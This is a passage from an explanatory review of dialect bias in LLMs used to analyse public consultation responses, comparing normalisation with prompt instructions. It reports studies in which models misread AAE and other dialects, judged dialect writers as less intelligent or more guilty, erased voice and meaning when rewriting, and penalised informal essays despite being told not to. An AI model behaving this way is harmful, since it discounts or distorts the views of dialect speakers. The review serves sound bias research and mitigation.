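# Alternatives to normalisation for handling dialect bias in LLM-processed consultations

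## How dialect bias enters the analysis of consultation responses

In a consultation, a public body invites written views on a proposal and must then report what people said. Residents, companies and community groups can send in more text than a small team of officials can read quickly, so some public bodies hand part of the reading to large language models (LLMs), programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and can then classify, summarise or write text. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a blog post from the UK housing ministry's digital team, describes a pilot that explored using AI to review, group and summarise responses to local plans. Central government also has its own tool, Consult. Demand for it exceeds capacity, according to the guidance page *Consult* (2026), and the government plans a full rollout across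 departments in 2027. *AI consultation analysis tool CAT evaluation*, an evaluation of the Department for Transport's tool, estimates that it saves around 50–70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

People answer consultations in different dialects of English. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own consistent grammar and vocabulary, such as Singapore English or African American English (AAE), the dialect researchers in this field have studied most. Standard English is the variety that schools teach and official writing uses. Its position is a social norm and does not make it more correct. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) treats it as an idealisation that no real community speaks.

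Register is how formal, casual, hesitant or polished a piece of writing is, whatever its dialect. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, says that dialect varies with the language user and register with the use. An AAE speaker can write both a careful objection to a planning application and a two-line complaint about the buses in AAE. Institutions tend to expect a particular combination of dialect and register, and Sharoff warns that they may disregard contributions that break those conventions.

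A response to a bus consultation might read, "Ain't nobody asked us. The 14 be late, and it's no shelter at the stop." In standard English this is "Nobody asked us. The 14 is usually late, and there is no shelter at the stop." Two texts with the same meaning, one in dialect and one in standard English, are called a matched pair. If a model's output differs between them because of the dialect, that difference is dialect bias.

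### What can go wrong at each step

The judge is the model that labels, scores or ranks the responses. According to *Consult*, from the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT), the judge in the UK tool first estimates whether each response agrees or disagrees with the proposal. The tool then uses those estimates, paired with the responses, to search for topics, so an early mistake carries over into that search. A judge that treats "ain't" and "nobody" as negatives that cancel out would turn a complaint about not being asked into a statement that somebody was asked.

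The model then builds a list of themes by proposing topics and merging similar ones, and officials review the result. The model may leave out a point that only dialect writers make, or merge it into a broader topic. Officials can add a missing theme, but only if they have read enough of the original responses to know that it is missing. The transport department's tool also looks for rare themes, which its evaluation calls "golden insights". Few responses support each of these themes, so the tool could miss one by misreading even a handful.

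The next step is theme mapping, in which the judge assigns each response to one or more of the agreed themes. A mistake at this step affects an individual respondent, such as the bus passenger whose remark about the shelter goes unrecorded or is assigned to the wrong theme.

Counting turns those assignments into the figures that ministers or councillors see, and it can make a dialect problem almost invisible. Suppose that 500 people raise a theme, 50 of them in dialect, and that the judge catches 90% of the standard English mentions but only 80% of the dialect ones. The count is 445, when it would have been 450 if the judge had read both groups equally well. Nobody checking the total would notice the five missing responses, yet dialect writers are twice as likely as the others to go uncounted. The loss is easier to see in a theme that only dialect writers raise, where the judge counts 40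 of 50 mentions.

Summaries carry a different risk because the model generates text. Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, tested six models and found that all favoured standard English continuations, even after text in AAE. When Fleisig and colleagues asked the older GPT-3.5 to answer everyday messages, its replies similarly kept 78% of the distinctive features of standard American English and 3% of those of AAE. Neither experiment involved summaries, and most public bodies want reports in standard English anyway. Standardising the language does harm when it removes meaning carried by the grammar. For example, "The 14 be late" describes a habit, so a summary that changes it to "the 14 is late" loses the frequency, which was the complaint. Content preservation is how much of what the writer said, including emphasis, frequency, certainty and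 attitude, survives processing.

Some analyses also score or rank responses, for example to select the best-argued submissions or choose quotations for the final report. An LLM judge can extract every point from the bus passenger's response and still rank it below a standard English version of the same response.

In most of these cases the judge gets the meaning wrong, which can be called misreading. In the ranking example it understands the meaning but gives the writer less credit, which is undervaluing. The two problems need different remedies, because telling the judge to be fair does not help it understand a meaning it missed, and improving its comprehension does not by itself remove a prejudice.

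### Misreading

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on which parts of a dialect cause problems. The researchers took three large sets of questions with fixed answer choices, covering search queries, school science and the 57 subjects of the MMLU test. They used a rule-based program to rewrite the questions in six English dialects but left the answer options in standard English. They then compared the accuracy of Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini.

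Their main result, a loss of up to about 20%, is based only on questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. The figures for Singapore English on MMLU, where the losses were largest, show how much this restriction affects the result.

| Model | Accuracy in standard English | Change across all altered questions | Change among questions first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
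| Gemma 2B | 34.1% | 0.0 points | −21.6 points |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | −2.8 points | −10.1 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.5% | −2.8 points | −11.2 points |

The last column covers only questions the model had answered correctly before the rewording, so the score could only fall, and almost any rewording would cause some loss. Gemma 2B scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, and the answers it gained in dialect balanced those it lost. The two stronger models still show a net loss, but of a few points rather than twenty. The larger figures still matter for a consultation because they show how often a change of dialect flips an individual answer, and a respondent whose comment is placed under the wrong theme is not helped by an opposite mistake about somebody else.

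Pan and colleagues also applied the grammar rules one at a time. Three of them caused most of the loss: existential "it" ("it's no shelter" for "there's no shelter"), the dropped verb "to be" ("she always studying"), and "y'all". On questions where the rule could apply, each one alone accounted for at least 45% of the total dialect loss, and for 64–85% in Appalachian, Southern and African American English. A public body could test for these three constructions. It could also test for constructions like "ain't nobody", which Wu and colleagues found triggered a preference for standard English in every model they examined.

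It is unclear how far this carries over to consultations. Theme mapping resembles a multiple-choice test in that the judge picks from a fixed list. But a consultation response often makes its point more than once, which gives the judge a second chance to understand it that a one-line exam question does not. However, the program that generated the dialect text may understate the problem. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work that found larger losses on AAE written by people than on AAE produced by rules.

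Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) ran a revised set of 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each in standard American English and in AAE. GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, scored 91.1% on the standard versions and 88.0% on the AAE ones. Unfamiliar spelling alone seems unlikely to explain the drop. When Yang added random character errors to standard English text or translated it into other languages, accuracy fell by between 0.04 and 1.23 points, compared with 3.09 for AAE. A separate model built to compare meanings rated the dialect and standard versions as close to equivalent, so the AAE versions still contained the information needed to solve the problems. These were reasoning problems, where one misread clause can spoil an answer, and the gap could be smaller when a model sorts opinions about a bypass.

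### Undervaluing

The standard test for undervaluing comes from the "matched guise" technique, in which sociolinguists play people recordings in two dialects and ask them to judge the speaker. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it to language models, using material including 2,019 African American English tweets with standard English translations. They placed each text in a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how probable the model made words like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. Because each tweet was paired with a translation, any difference in the results between the two versions has to come from the dialect.

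The differences were large enough to change decisions. When the models judged a hypothetical defendant from only a short text by that person, they convicted in 68.7% of cases if the text was in AAE and 62.1% if it was in standard English. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and no public body would run a trial this way. The more lasting finding is that larger models processed AAE better than smaller ones but showed more covert prejudice against its speakers. Fleisig and colleagues found something similar when they told models to imitate the writer's style. GPT-4 understood the text better than GPT-3.5, but stereotyping rose by 18%. This is the best evidence that misreading and undervaluing are separate problems, since comprehension improved while stereotyping got worse.

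The effect also occurs with German dialects, so it is not confined to AAE or to the racial history of the United States. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven German dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with standard German versions that a native speaker had checked. They showed both versions to a model as the work of "Writer A" and "Writer B". In one task the model assigned adjectives to the writers; in another it chose between them, for example by matching each to a job. The bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no tendency either way and 1 means the model made the stereotypical choice every time.

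All ten models showed significant bias. On the trait "uneducated", GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for adjectives and 0.91 for decisions, meaning it made the stereotypical decision more than 19 times in 20. On every trait except "friendly", dialect produced more bias than standard German with random errors added, so here too messy text alone does not explain the bias. The larger model in a family was more biased in all 22 decision comparisons that showed a significant difference. Stating that a writer used a dialect usually increased the bias.

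Scores this close to the maximum partly reflect the design. The model had to assign each adjective to one of two writers whose texts differed only in dialect, so even a slight tendency could settle every choice. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of comparison by having three models rate AAE tweets and their standard English versions from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, first separately and then together. When the texts were rated separately, most traits showed small or moderate gaps, with some of the largest on how articulate or incoherent the text seemed. Showing the pair together widened most of the gaps, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect grew by about half. Further versions of Llama did not show this amplification consistently. For a consultation team, asking an LLM judge to rank a batch of responses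 against each other probably carries more risk of dialect bias than having it score them one by one.

Comparing AAE with standard American English cannot show whether models react to race or to prestige. In the most recent work, Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison. Their paper, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, won a best paper award at the AIES conference on AI ethics in October 2026. The study used 260 groups of sentences with identical meanings, ten models with downloadable weights, and more than half a million scored judgements of the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate (Dalhousie News, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026). Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large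 language models*, that the bias is in the probabilities a model assigns to words, so ordinary checks of its finished output will not catch it.

Dialect bias matters to a consultation team when it affects the model's output, as it did in the job choices in the German study and the ratings of the tweets. It is much less certain whether it affects theme mapping. None of these experiments tested that task, and a model that only has to decide whether a response mentions bus shelters does not need to assess the person who wrote it. The risk is clearer when the model is told to judge quality, for example by identifying which responses are well argued or too incoherent to use. Yang found that even the models developers use to score answers during training have dialect preferences, though the direction of these preferences changes with the topic.

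### Five approaches

A public body that wants to deal with these problems has five main approaches to choose from:

- Normalisation means rewriting each response into standard English before the judge analyses it.
- An instruction in the prompt can tell the judge to ignore register and attend only to what the writer said.
- Developers can train the judge on matched pairs, or steer its internal calculations while it runs, so that both versions of a text get the same result.
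- Analysts can keep the original response next to the rewrite, so that the judge and the officials who check its work have both.
- Analysts can measure the judge's errors for each dialect group on a sample that people have labelled by hand, and use those error rates to correct the results.

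## Rewriting responses into standard English first

With normalisation, the judge reads the rewritten response as if the respondent had sent it. The bus passenger's "Ain't nobody asked us" reaches the judge as "Nobody asked us", alongside responses originally written in standard English.

### The case for rewriting

Normalisation can address both misreading and undervaluing. If the rewrite removes "ain't" and "nobody", a judge cannot misread them as negatives that cancel out, and it cannot mark a writer down for dialect that is no longer in the text. A perfect rewrite would turn both halves of a matched pair into the same text, so dialect could not affect the judgement. An instruction to be fair cannot guarantee this, because the judge still reads the dialect.

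The method also requires little of a public body. It leaves the judge unchanged, so it works even with a commercial model whose internals the body cannot modify, and the body can keep the same rewriting step if it changes supplier. Officials can compare the rewritten response with the original and debate whether a sentence is right, which they could not do with a change to the numbers inside a model. A person or a model will usually restate the dialect responses for the final report anyway, and restating them at the start makes the result easier to check than a summary that blends hundreds of responses.

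The benefit of rewriting is easiest to see when a model handles a dialect poorly. *ViDia2Std* (Ta, Dinh and Nguyen, 2026), a study of Vietnamese dialects, includes a dialect sentence that means "My wife doesn't know you". Gemini 2.5 Flash translated it directly as "I don't know where you are", and Claude Sonnet 4 as "I don't know what you're saying". Both models translated it correctly after it was rewritten in standard Vietnamese. In a consultation, errors this serious would put a response under the wrong theme or under none.

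In *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules*, Dimakis, Pavlopoulos and Anastasopoulos (2025) point out that a model with little knowledge of a dialect already loses much of its form and meaning while processing it, so they see little extra harm in an explicit rewrite. They also cite a survey of German dialect speakers, who cared more about technology understanding their dialect than writing it. This argument is convincing for the small Greek dialects they studied. It is weaker for AAE, because a bad rewrite can do more harm when the judge already understands most of the dialect, and Yang found GPT-5.5 only about three points less accurate in AAE than in standard English.

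### How a model rewrites a response

The simplest method is few-shot prompting, in which the prompt asks for a standard version and includes a few worked examples. Dimakis and colleagues wrote a prompt for Greek that names the region a text comes from, gives three examples and adds instructions to prevent faults they had noticed. Models tended to treat dialect as informal and produce stiff, official prose, so the researchers included an instruction to keep the style and not make it more official. Models also replaced words that standard Greek shares with the dialect, so another instruction was to use the related standard word where one exists and a different word only where none does.

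Grammar rules can make the rewrite more reliable. Dimakis and colleagues put such rules in a short program that makes 14 kinds of text replacement before the text reaches the model. In northern Greek dialects, for example, an unstressed "o" becomes "u", which makes the word for "the" look like the standard word for "neither". Without the rules, the model turned a proverb that reads "God and the neighbour" into "Neither God nor the neighbour", but it got the proverb right when the rules were applied.

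The rules can also go into the prompt. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) listed 11 grammatical features of AAE, with an explanation and examples for each, and used the list to turn standard English exam questions into AAE. A public body could use a similar list to turn dialect responses into standard English. When the researchers converted their AAE questions back into standard English, 93.7% kept an equivalent meaning. This was a fairly easy test, because a model had produced the AAE by applying the list to tidy standard English. Even at that rate, the meaning of about 30 in every 500 dialect responses would change.

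A more expensive option is to train a model to do the rewriting. Ta and colleagues had nine native speakers convert Facebook comments from all 63 Vietnamese provinces into standard Vietnamese, then trained five small models on most of the resulting 13,657 sentence pairs. Few public bodies would build such a collection for one consultation, though a national government might for a dialect it often encounters.

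Any method with dialect-specific rules or examples depends on identifying the dialect correctly. The Greek proverbs were labelled by region, but consultation responses usually are not, and a postcode is a poor guide to how somebody writes. Applying the wrong rule can seriously distort the meaning. The sound "do", for example, means "what" in Pontic Greek but usually "the" in other Greek dialects. *DialectLLM* (2026), which tests models on nine varieties of English, suggests that misidentifying a dialect can cause errors in later tasks such as answering questions.

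Rules also cover only what linguists have written down. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024), AAE speakers rewrote test questions in their own words, and some of their most distinctive phrases were ones no grammar rule would produce. For instance, an instruction to "encode" an answer became "wrap it up". Models lost more accuracy on these questions than on standard questions altered by rules, even when the researchers applied as many rules as they could. A normaliser that relies on a list of grammar rules would probably handle "it's no shelter" but fail on an unfamiliar idiom.

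### What happened to the Greek proverbs

The Greek study is useful because it followed normalised texts through to the conclusions researchers drew from them. It covered 500 proverbs from each of 23 places. Dimakis and colleagues tried four ways of normalising them, using GPT-4o and the open model Llama 3.1 70B. Three native Greek speakers then scored a sample from 1 to 5 on form (how fluent and free of dialect the result was) and on how well it kept the original meaning, including the style.

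| Method | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, three examples plus rules | 4.68 | 4.62 |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 4.46 | 4.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three examples plus rules | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, nine examples | 2.52 | 2.34 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the rules did, although the rules improved meaning more than form with both models. The top scores look close to perfect, but the sample was small, with agreement statistics that correspond to 27 proverbs. The raters were also not native speakers of every dialect, and a wrong but plausible replacement will look fine to a rater who does not know the dialect word. This is a serious problem because the main failure the raters noticed involved dialect words with no relative in standard Greek, which the model had to guess from context.

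The researchers then used the best method to repeat an earlier experiment in which programs learned to guess where a proverb came from. They measured success with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a region's proverbs a program finds with how many of its guesses are right. The best program scored 0.33 on the original proverbs and 0.13 on the normalised ones. Scores for individual regions had reached 0.81 before normalisation, but none was above 0.35 afterwards. The programs had been relying on spelling, and the four terms most strongly associated with the south were all spellings of "and".

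Normalising the proverbs also changed how the regions were grouped by similarity. With the original texts, Pontus and Cyprus formed one group and all the other regions formed a second, although Pontus and Cyprus are far apart and have no particular connection. With the normalised texts, one group consisted mostly of islands and coastal regions and the other of mainland ones. Skyros and Lesbos, two islands with historical ties to the northern mainland, fell into the mainland group. In another test on the normalised proverbs, "cold" and "winter" were among the strongest indicators of a northern origin.

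For a consultation team, this is some of the best evidence for normalisation. Topic-finding software also groups texts by similarity, so it could group dialect responses by how people wrote them, and analysts might mistake the group for a theme. Normalising first makes it more likely that the groups reflect what people wrote about. Dimakis and colleagues judged the new map better because it fitted what they knew of Greek geography and history, which is a reasonable argument but not a measurement. The two maps would also have led an analyst to different conclusions about which regions belong together. If a rewriting step can change a finding that much, a consultation report should mention that the team used one.

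### Whether the judge does better afterwards

The Vietnamese study compares using dialect text directly with rewriting it first. Ta and colleagues had six systems translate 600 dialect sentences into English, once from the original and once from a version that their trained model had normalised. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to assess whether each translation was complete and accurate enough to accept.

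| Translation system | Accepted, original text | Accepted, normalised text | Sentences improved | Sentences made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure AI Translator | 11.3% | 22.3% | 88 | 22 |
| Google Cloud Translation | 38.3% | 45.8% | 88 | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.0% | 57.0% | 102 | 42 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 51.3% | 64.2% | 125 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.5% | 63.2% | 102 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.8% | 67.0% | 78 | 47 |

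Every system improved, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, which translated the original text best, improved least. For that model, normalising made three sentences worse for every five it fixed. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for a rewrite to correct, but the rewrite can still introduce new ones.

The researchers reviewed all 252 cases in which a translation was judged worse after normalisation, and found that the normaliser had changed the meaning in 17.5% of them. In 46.8% the normalised sentence was correct but the translation system handled it badly, and in the remaining 35.7% Gemini had given different verdicts on translations of equal quality. Ta and colleagues take this as a sign that their normaliser is reliable. For a public body, however, a response that the judge misreads only after rewriting is a drawback of rewriting, whichever component made the error. The count also leaves out sentences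 whose meaning the normaliser changed but whose translation was unacceptable both before and after normalisation.

A second experiment more closely resembles a consultation. An existing Vietnamese sentiment model sorted 1,603 dialect comments into positive, neutral and negative, much as the UK government's tool first estimates whether people agree or disagree. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 62.1% after normalisation, with 265 comments corrected and 80 newly wrong. Most of the improvement was in negative comments, of which the model recognised 45% in their original form and 62% after rewriting. Results for positive comments got slightly worse, with 12 corrected and 28 newly wrong. If the same pattern occurred in a consultation, normalisation would change the measured balance between support and opposition as well as the number of errors. Here the change mostly brought the results closer to the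 study's labels, but two LLMs supplied those labels, so the accuracy figures show agreement with those models rather than with the people who wrote the comments.

The results for AAE are less favourable. Lin and colleagues built a test called ReDial by having 13 AAE speakers rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Between September and December 2024 they tested models from five families on both versions. When the models answered directly, they solved an average of 59.7% of the standard English problems and 52.9% of the AAE ones. The researchers then told models to rephrase each question in standard English before answering it. This generally helped, but the models still did worse on the AAE questions than they had on the standard English ones without the extra instruction. They also wrote more text, which makes each answer more expensive.

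The instruction to rephrase generally raised scores on the standard English questions as well, so part of the benefit must come from something other than removing dialect, perhaps from restating a problem before solving it. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step, with no mention of dialect, cut the gap between its scores on the two versions from 11.6 points to 4.3. The set-up also differed from a typical consultation pipeline, because the model rephrased the question and answered it in one go, with the original still in the prompt. The model could in principle check the original if the rephrasing went wrong, which a judge that receives only the rewrite cannot do.

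ReDial's problems are harder to normalise accurately than most consultation responses would be, because changing one quantity or condition makes the answer wrong. Deciding whether somebody is complaining about a bus needs less precision. Neither study includes a current frontier model, but results from the systems they did test suggest that rewriting becomes less worthwhile as judges get better at reading dialect. Rewriting probably helps most when the judge is small, cheap or old, or when the dialect is one that even good models have rarely seen.

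### Facts that the grammar carries

A rewrite can remove facts as well as style. Suppose a resident writes, "They been cut the 42, and my mama be waiting in the dark." The grammar conveys two facts about time. The *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS, an online atlas of pidgin and creole languages, explains that a stressed "been" before a past-tense verb puts a completed event in the distant past. Linguists write this form as BIN, and "Sue BIN sung" means "Sue sang a long time ago". The "be" in "be waiting" marks a habit, as in "The 14 be late".

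A faithful rewrite of the response would therefore be "They cut the 42 a long time ago, and my mother is often waiting in the dark." A careless rewrite, such as "They have cut the 42, and my mother is waiting in the dark," reads well and keeps the other details, but it makes the cut sound recent and could describe a single evening's wait.

How much this matters depends on the step. It probably wouldn't affect theme mapping, because both versions belong under route closures and safety after dark, but it might distort a summary. The resident was describing the lasting effects of an old decision. If the council is consulting on new cuts, the careless version looks like an objection to one of them, or like a mistake if the 42 is not on the list. An official judging how serious the problem is would also want to know that it happens regularly.

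This is difficult even for a careful normaliser, because ordinary spelling does not show stress. *Investigation of the Effect of Contextual Factors on BIN Production in AAE* notes that AAE also has the ordinary "been" of standard English, as in "she has been ill". The model therefore has to work out from the context which one the writer meant. People who know the dialect have to do the same when reading, but they can stay unsure or ask a colleague, whereas a rewrite has to settle on one reading. The judge then receives a sentence with no sign that the original was ambiguous.

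Professionals who restate AAE for the official record also make serious mistakes. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested court reporters in Philadelphia, who need 95% or 98% accuracy to qualify, depending on the certifying body. Each reporter transcribed 83 recorded sentences of everyday AAE, according to Defender Network, a news outlet. Their accuracy was 82.9%, and their errors changed the content in 31% of the 2,241 transcriptions, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019). The study also found that the reporters often could not show that they had understood a sentence, and that some errors changed the record of who had done what.

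Transcribing speech is harder than rewriting text in one respect, because the reporters also had to cope with unfamiliar pronunciation. A language model may also know more AAE grammar than they did, and the study did not compare the two. The result still matters for the claim that officials can check a rewrite by reading it. The reporters were experienced, certified and concentrating on every word, yet they changed the meaning of almost a third of the sentences. An official who does not know the dialect could compare "They been cut the 42" with "They have cut the 42" and see nothing wrong.

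### Politeness, voice and reasons

Other losses are harder to call factual, but they affect how strongly or respectfully a person seems to have spoken. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, measured these losses in 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English. They listed 108 expressions typical of the three non-American varieties and had five small open models (seven or eight billion parameters) rewrite every text under three different prompts. They then counted the expressions that had disappeared from the 22,350 rewrites.

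When prompted to make text more professional and grammatically correct, the models erased 71.5% of politeness markers and similar signals, such as "kindly", "respected sir" and the Singaporean particle "lah". They erased 56.3% of distinctive grammatical constructions, such as "discuss about", and 37.1% of distinctive vocabulary. Preserving a text's content includes preserving the writer's attitude, and the models erased signals of attitude most often. "Lah", for example, can change how assertive a sentence sounds.

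The paper gives two overall rates, 53.1% and 10.26%, which differ because the researchers used different denominators. The texts contained 624 marked expressions, and five models rewrote each text, giving 3,120 possible erasures. With the prompt for professional text, the models made 1,657 of these erasures, or 53.1%. The 10.26% figure is an average over whole rewrites, across all three prompts. The paper describes leaving out texts with no marked expression, but its published sample sizes count all 1,490 texts for each model, including the 539 in American English. Including texts with nothing to erase would lower the average sharply.

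If 20 of 100 responses each contain one marked expression and rewriting removes 10 of those expressions, the loss is 50% per expression and 10% per response. A public body that wants to know what happens to people who write in a distinctive way should look at the rate per expression, so 53.1% is the more relevant figure.

That figure probably overstates the damage that a well-designed normaliser would do, because a request for professional prose encourages a model to remove anything unusual. Asking only for better clarity and grammar reduced the average loss by 19%. Also asking the model to preserve cultural voice and regional expressions reduced it by 29%, from 11.6% to 8.2% per rewrite, so most of the loss remained.

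The request to preserve also had a side effect in one model, Mistral 7B, where cases in which the expression stayed but lost its original function rose from 8% to 23%. The paper's example is a "kindly" that survives as general politeness but no longer shows deference to a superior. This category is less reliable than the counts because it depends on a judgement about social meaning, and Navneet and colleagues did not run a study with speakers of the varieties. They also tried forcing the model to copy marked expressions unchanged, which cut erasure by 47% on a sample of 200 texts, but this method can protect only expressions already on a list.

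Larger and newer models behave similarly. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with instructions to improve them, rewrite them, or improve them while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. The stories averaged 244 words and came from oral histories, online forums and similar sources. Van Nuenen did not choose them for dialect, so the study shows how rewriting affects informal English in general. A resident's account of months of missed buses is more like these stories than like an exam question.

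All three models changed the texts in the same direction on all 13 measured features. Contractions fell by 31% and words such as "I" and "my" by 9%, while vocabulary became more varied and commas increased by 67%. Asking the models to "rewrite" instead of "improve" made almost no difference. The voice-preserving instruction reduced the average size of the change by 32%, close to the reduction in Navneet's study despite the different models, texts and measures. It was better at limiting what the models tended to add, such as emotional words and longer words, than at preserving what they tended to remove, and it reduced the loss of first-person words by only about 10–15%. Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), cited by van Nuenen, found that even requests to correct only the grammar made text more formal and less personal, with some drift in meaning.

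For a consultation, the most worrying change is in how people explain themselves. The rewrites used fewer connecting words, such as "because" and "therefore", even with the voice-preserving instruction. They also used more abstract nouns, such as "situation". One writer said, "As I've left school, I don't have many friends." GPT-5.4 changed this to "Since leaving school, I have not had many friends", which can be read as describing when the problem began rather than why. A public body often has to report people's reasons as well as their views. If rewriting weakens the link between "I oppose the closure" and "because my shift ends at eleven", the judge may record the objection without the reason.

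The models differed a great deal. By van Nuenen's measure, Gemini changed the stories more than twice as much as GPT-5.4. In Navneet's study, the average loss under the prompt for professional text ranged from 3.5% for Qwen3 8B to 20.5% for Mistral 7B. A public body that chooses normalisation should therefore test several models as rewriters, since the best model for judging may not be the best for rewriting.

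### Why a high similarity score can hide a lost meaning

The usual automatic check on a rewrite is an embedding similarity score. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

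A score of 1 means the vectors point in exactly the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

A simplified example shows how a rewrite can lose a fact with little effect on the score. Suppose a vector had five numbers, one each for the bus route, the mother, the waiting, the darkness and the fact that it happens regularly. The original response would be (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and a rewrite that lost only the regularity would be (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). The dot product is 4 and the lengths are √5 and √4, so the cosine similarity is about 0.89. In a response with 20 such elements, losing one would still leave a score of about 0.97. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and no single number represents a fact, but the basic problem is the same. Most of a text's content is its subject matter, which a rewrite nearly always keeps, while "how often" or "how long ago" may depend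 on one short word.

The rewritten stories had average similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model. Random pairs of stories scored 0.22, so each rewrite clearly told the same story as its original. Van Nuenen concludes that the models mainly changed style, not meaning. That may be true overall, but a score in this range cannot show that a particular "because" or "usually" survived, and the study's finding about connecting words suggests that some did not.

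Using similarity to choose between models could even favour the wrong one. In Navneet's study, Mistral 7B had the highest average similarity (0.86) but erased the most expressions, while Qwen3 8B had the lowest (0.59) but erased the fewest. Across all the rewrites, the amount of erasure explained only about 6% of the variation in similarity. The researchers see this as good news because a model can keep cultural expressions without losing similarity, but it also makes the score almost useless for detecting erasure.

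Asking another LLM whether the meaning has changed is more direct, but its judgement can be unreliable. In the Vietnamese study, more than a third of the apparent failures came from the checking model. A public body can get a clearer answer from a small set of test sentences like the one about the 42. A speaker of the dialect first lists what each rewrite must keep, including when something happened, how often, who did it and how sure the writer was. Before any model rewrites real responses, officials can count how many of those points each one preserves.

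## Telling the model to ignore register

All of those losses come from changing the text. The simplest alternative leaves each response as the writer sent it and adds a sentence or two to the prompt telling the judge to consider a response's content and disregard its polish. "Ain't nobody asked us" then keeps its emphasis, and an official who checks the result reads the same words the judge was given.

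Rewriting needs an extra model call for every dialect response, whereas an instruction to ignore register can be added to the existing prompt. A public body can use the same fifty-word instruction for every response, so it does not have to work out who writes in which dialect. It can do this with a commercial model and remove the instruction if it does harm.

There is some reason to expect recent models to follow an instruction to ignore register. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had models review research papers in native-sounding and non-native-sounding versions. Under an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no clear preference between the two. When told to give substantial weight to linguistic style, it scored the native-sounding version higher 4.3 times as often as it scored the other version higher. Since an instruction can create a preference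 for style, a different instruction might remove one. A careless prompt, such as a request to pick out "well-written" responses, could also introduce the bias that officials want to avoid.

### What to write in the prompt

A basic version for a consultation might read:

> Judge only what the response says. Do not mark it down for spelling, grammar, dialect or informality, and do not give extra credit for polish.

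A useful instruction is more specific than the general request for objectivity that many prompts already include. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote a warning against favouring confident answers. It names the tendency, lists phrases that can trigger it, such as "beyond any doubt", and adds that a tentative answer may still be correct.

Telling the judge to ignore style is different from telling it which dialect a writer uses. Naming the dialect gives the judge information about the person, which could help it interpret the grammar but could also bring in stereotypes. It usually increased the bias in the German study, and Kondapally and colleagues found that it widened the gaps for two of their three models when the texts appeared side by side. A public body can instead explain the grammar without naming the dialect, for example by telling the judge that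 "it's no shelter" can mean "there is no shelter".

### A penalty that survived the instruction

The clearest evidence against relying on an instruction comes from marking students' work. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammar mistakes, one in casual language and one with non-native phrasing. One casual maths answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked the originals and the 180 altered answers out of 10. The prompt told them to disregard grammar, spelling and style, and added: "Do NOT penalize for informal language or non-standard English."

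The informal essays still lost an average of 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen. Essays with non-native phrasing lost 1.35 and 0.90 points, and those with grammar mistakes lost 0.60 and 0.30. Llama's penalty for informality was consistent, as its average and effect size imply that at least 19 of the 20 informal essays scored below their originals.

In mathematics and programming, the models deducted almost nothing. The only significant loss was the 0.40 points Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing in mathematics. Theme mapping is probably closer to these subjects than to essay marking, because whether a response mentions a bus shelter has a definite answer. Choosing the best-argued responses is closer to marking essays. The difference between the subjects may be somewhat smaller than these results suggest, though, because both models gave most maths answers nearly full marks, which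 makes a small penalty hard to detect.

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that prompting failed and that the bias probably lies too deep for an instruction to override. Their results show that bias remained, but not how much the instruction helped, because every run included it. Measuring its effect takes four average scores, for the formal and informal versions with and without the instruction:

effect of instruction = (formal − informal, without it) − (formal − informal, with it)

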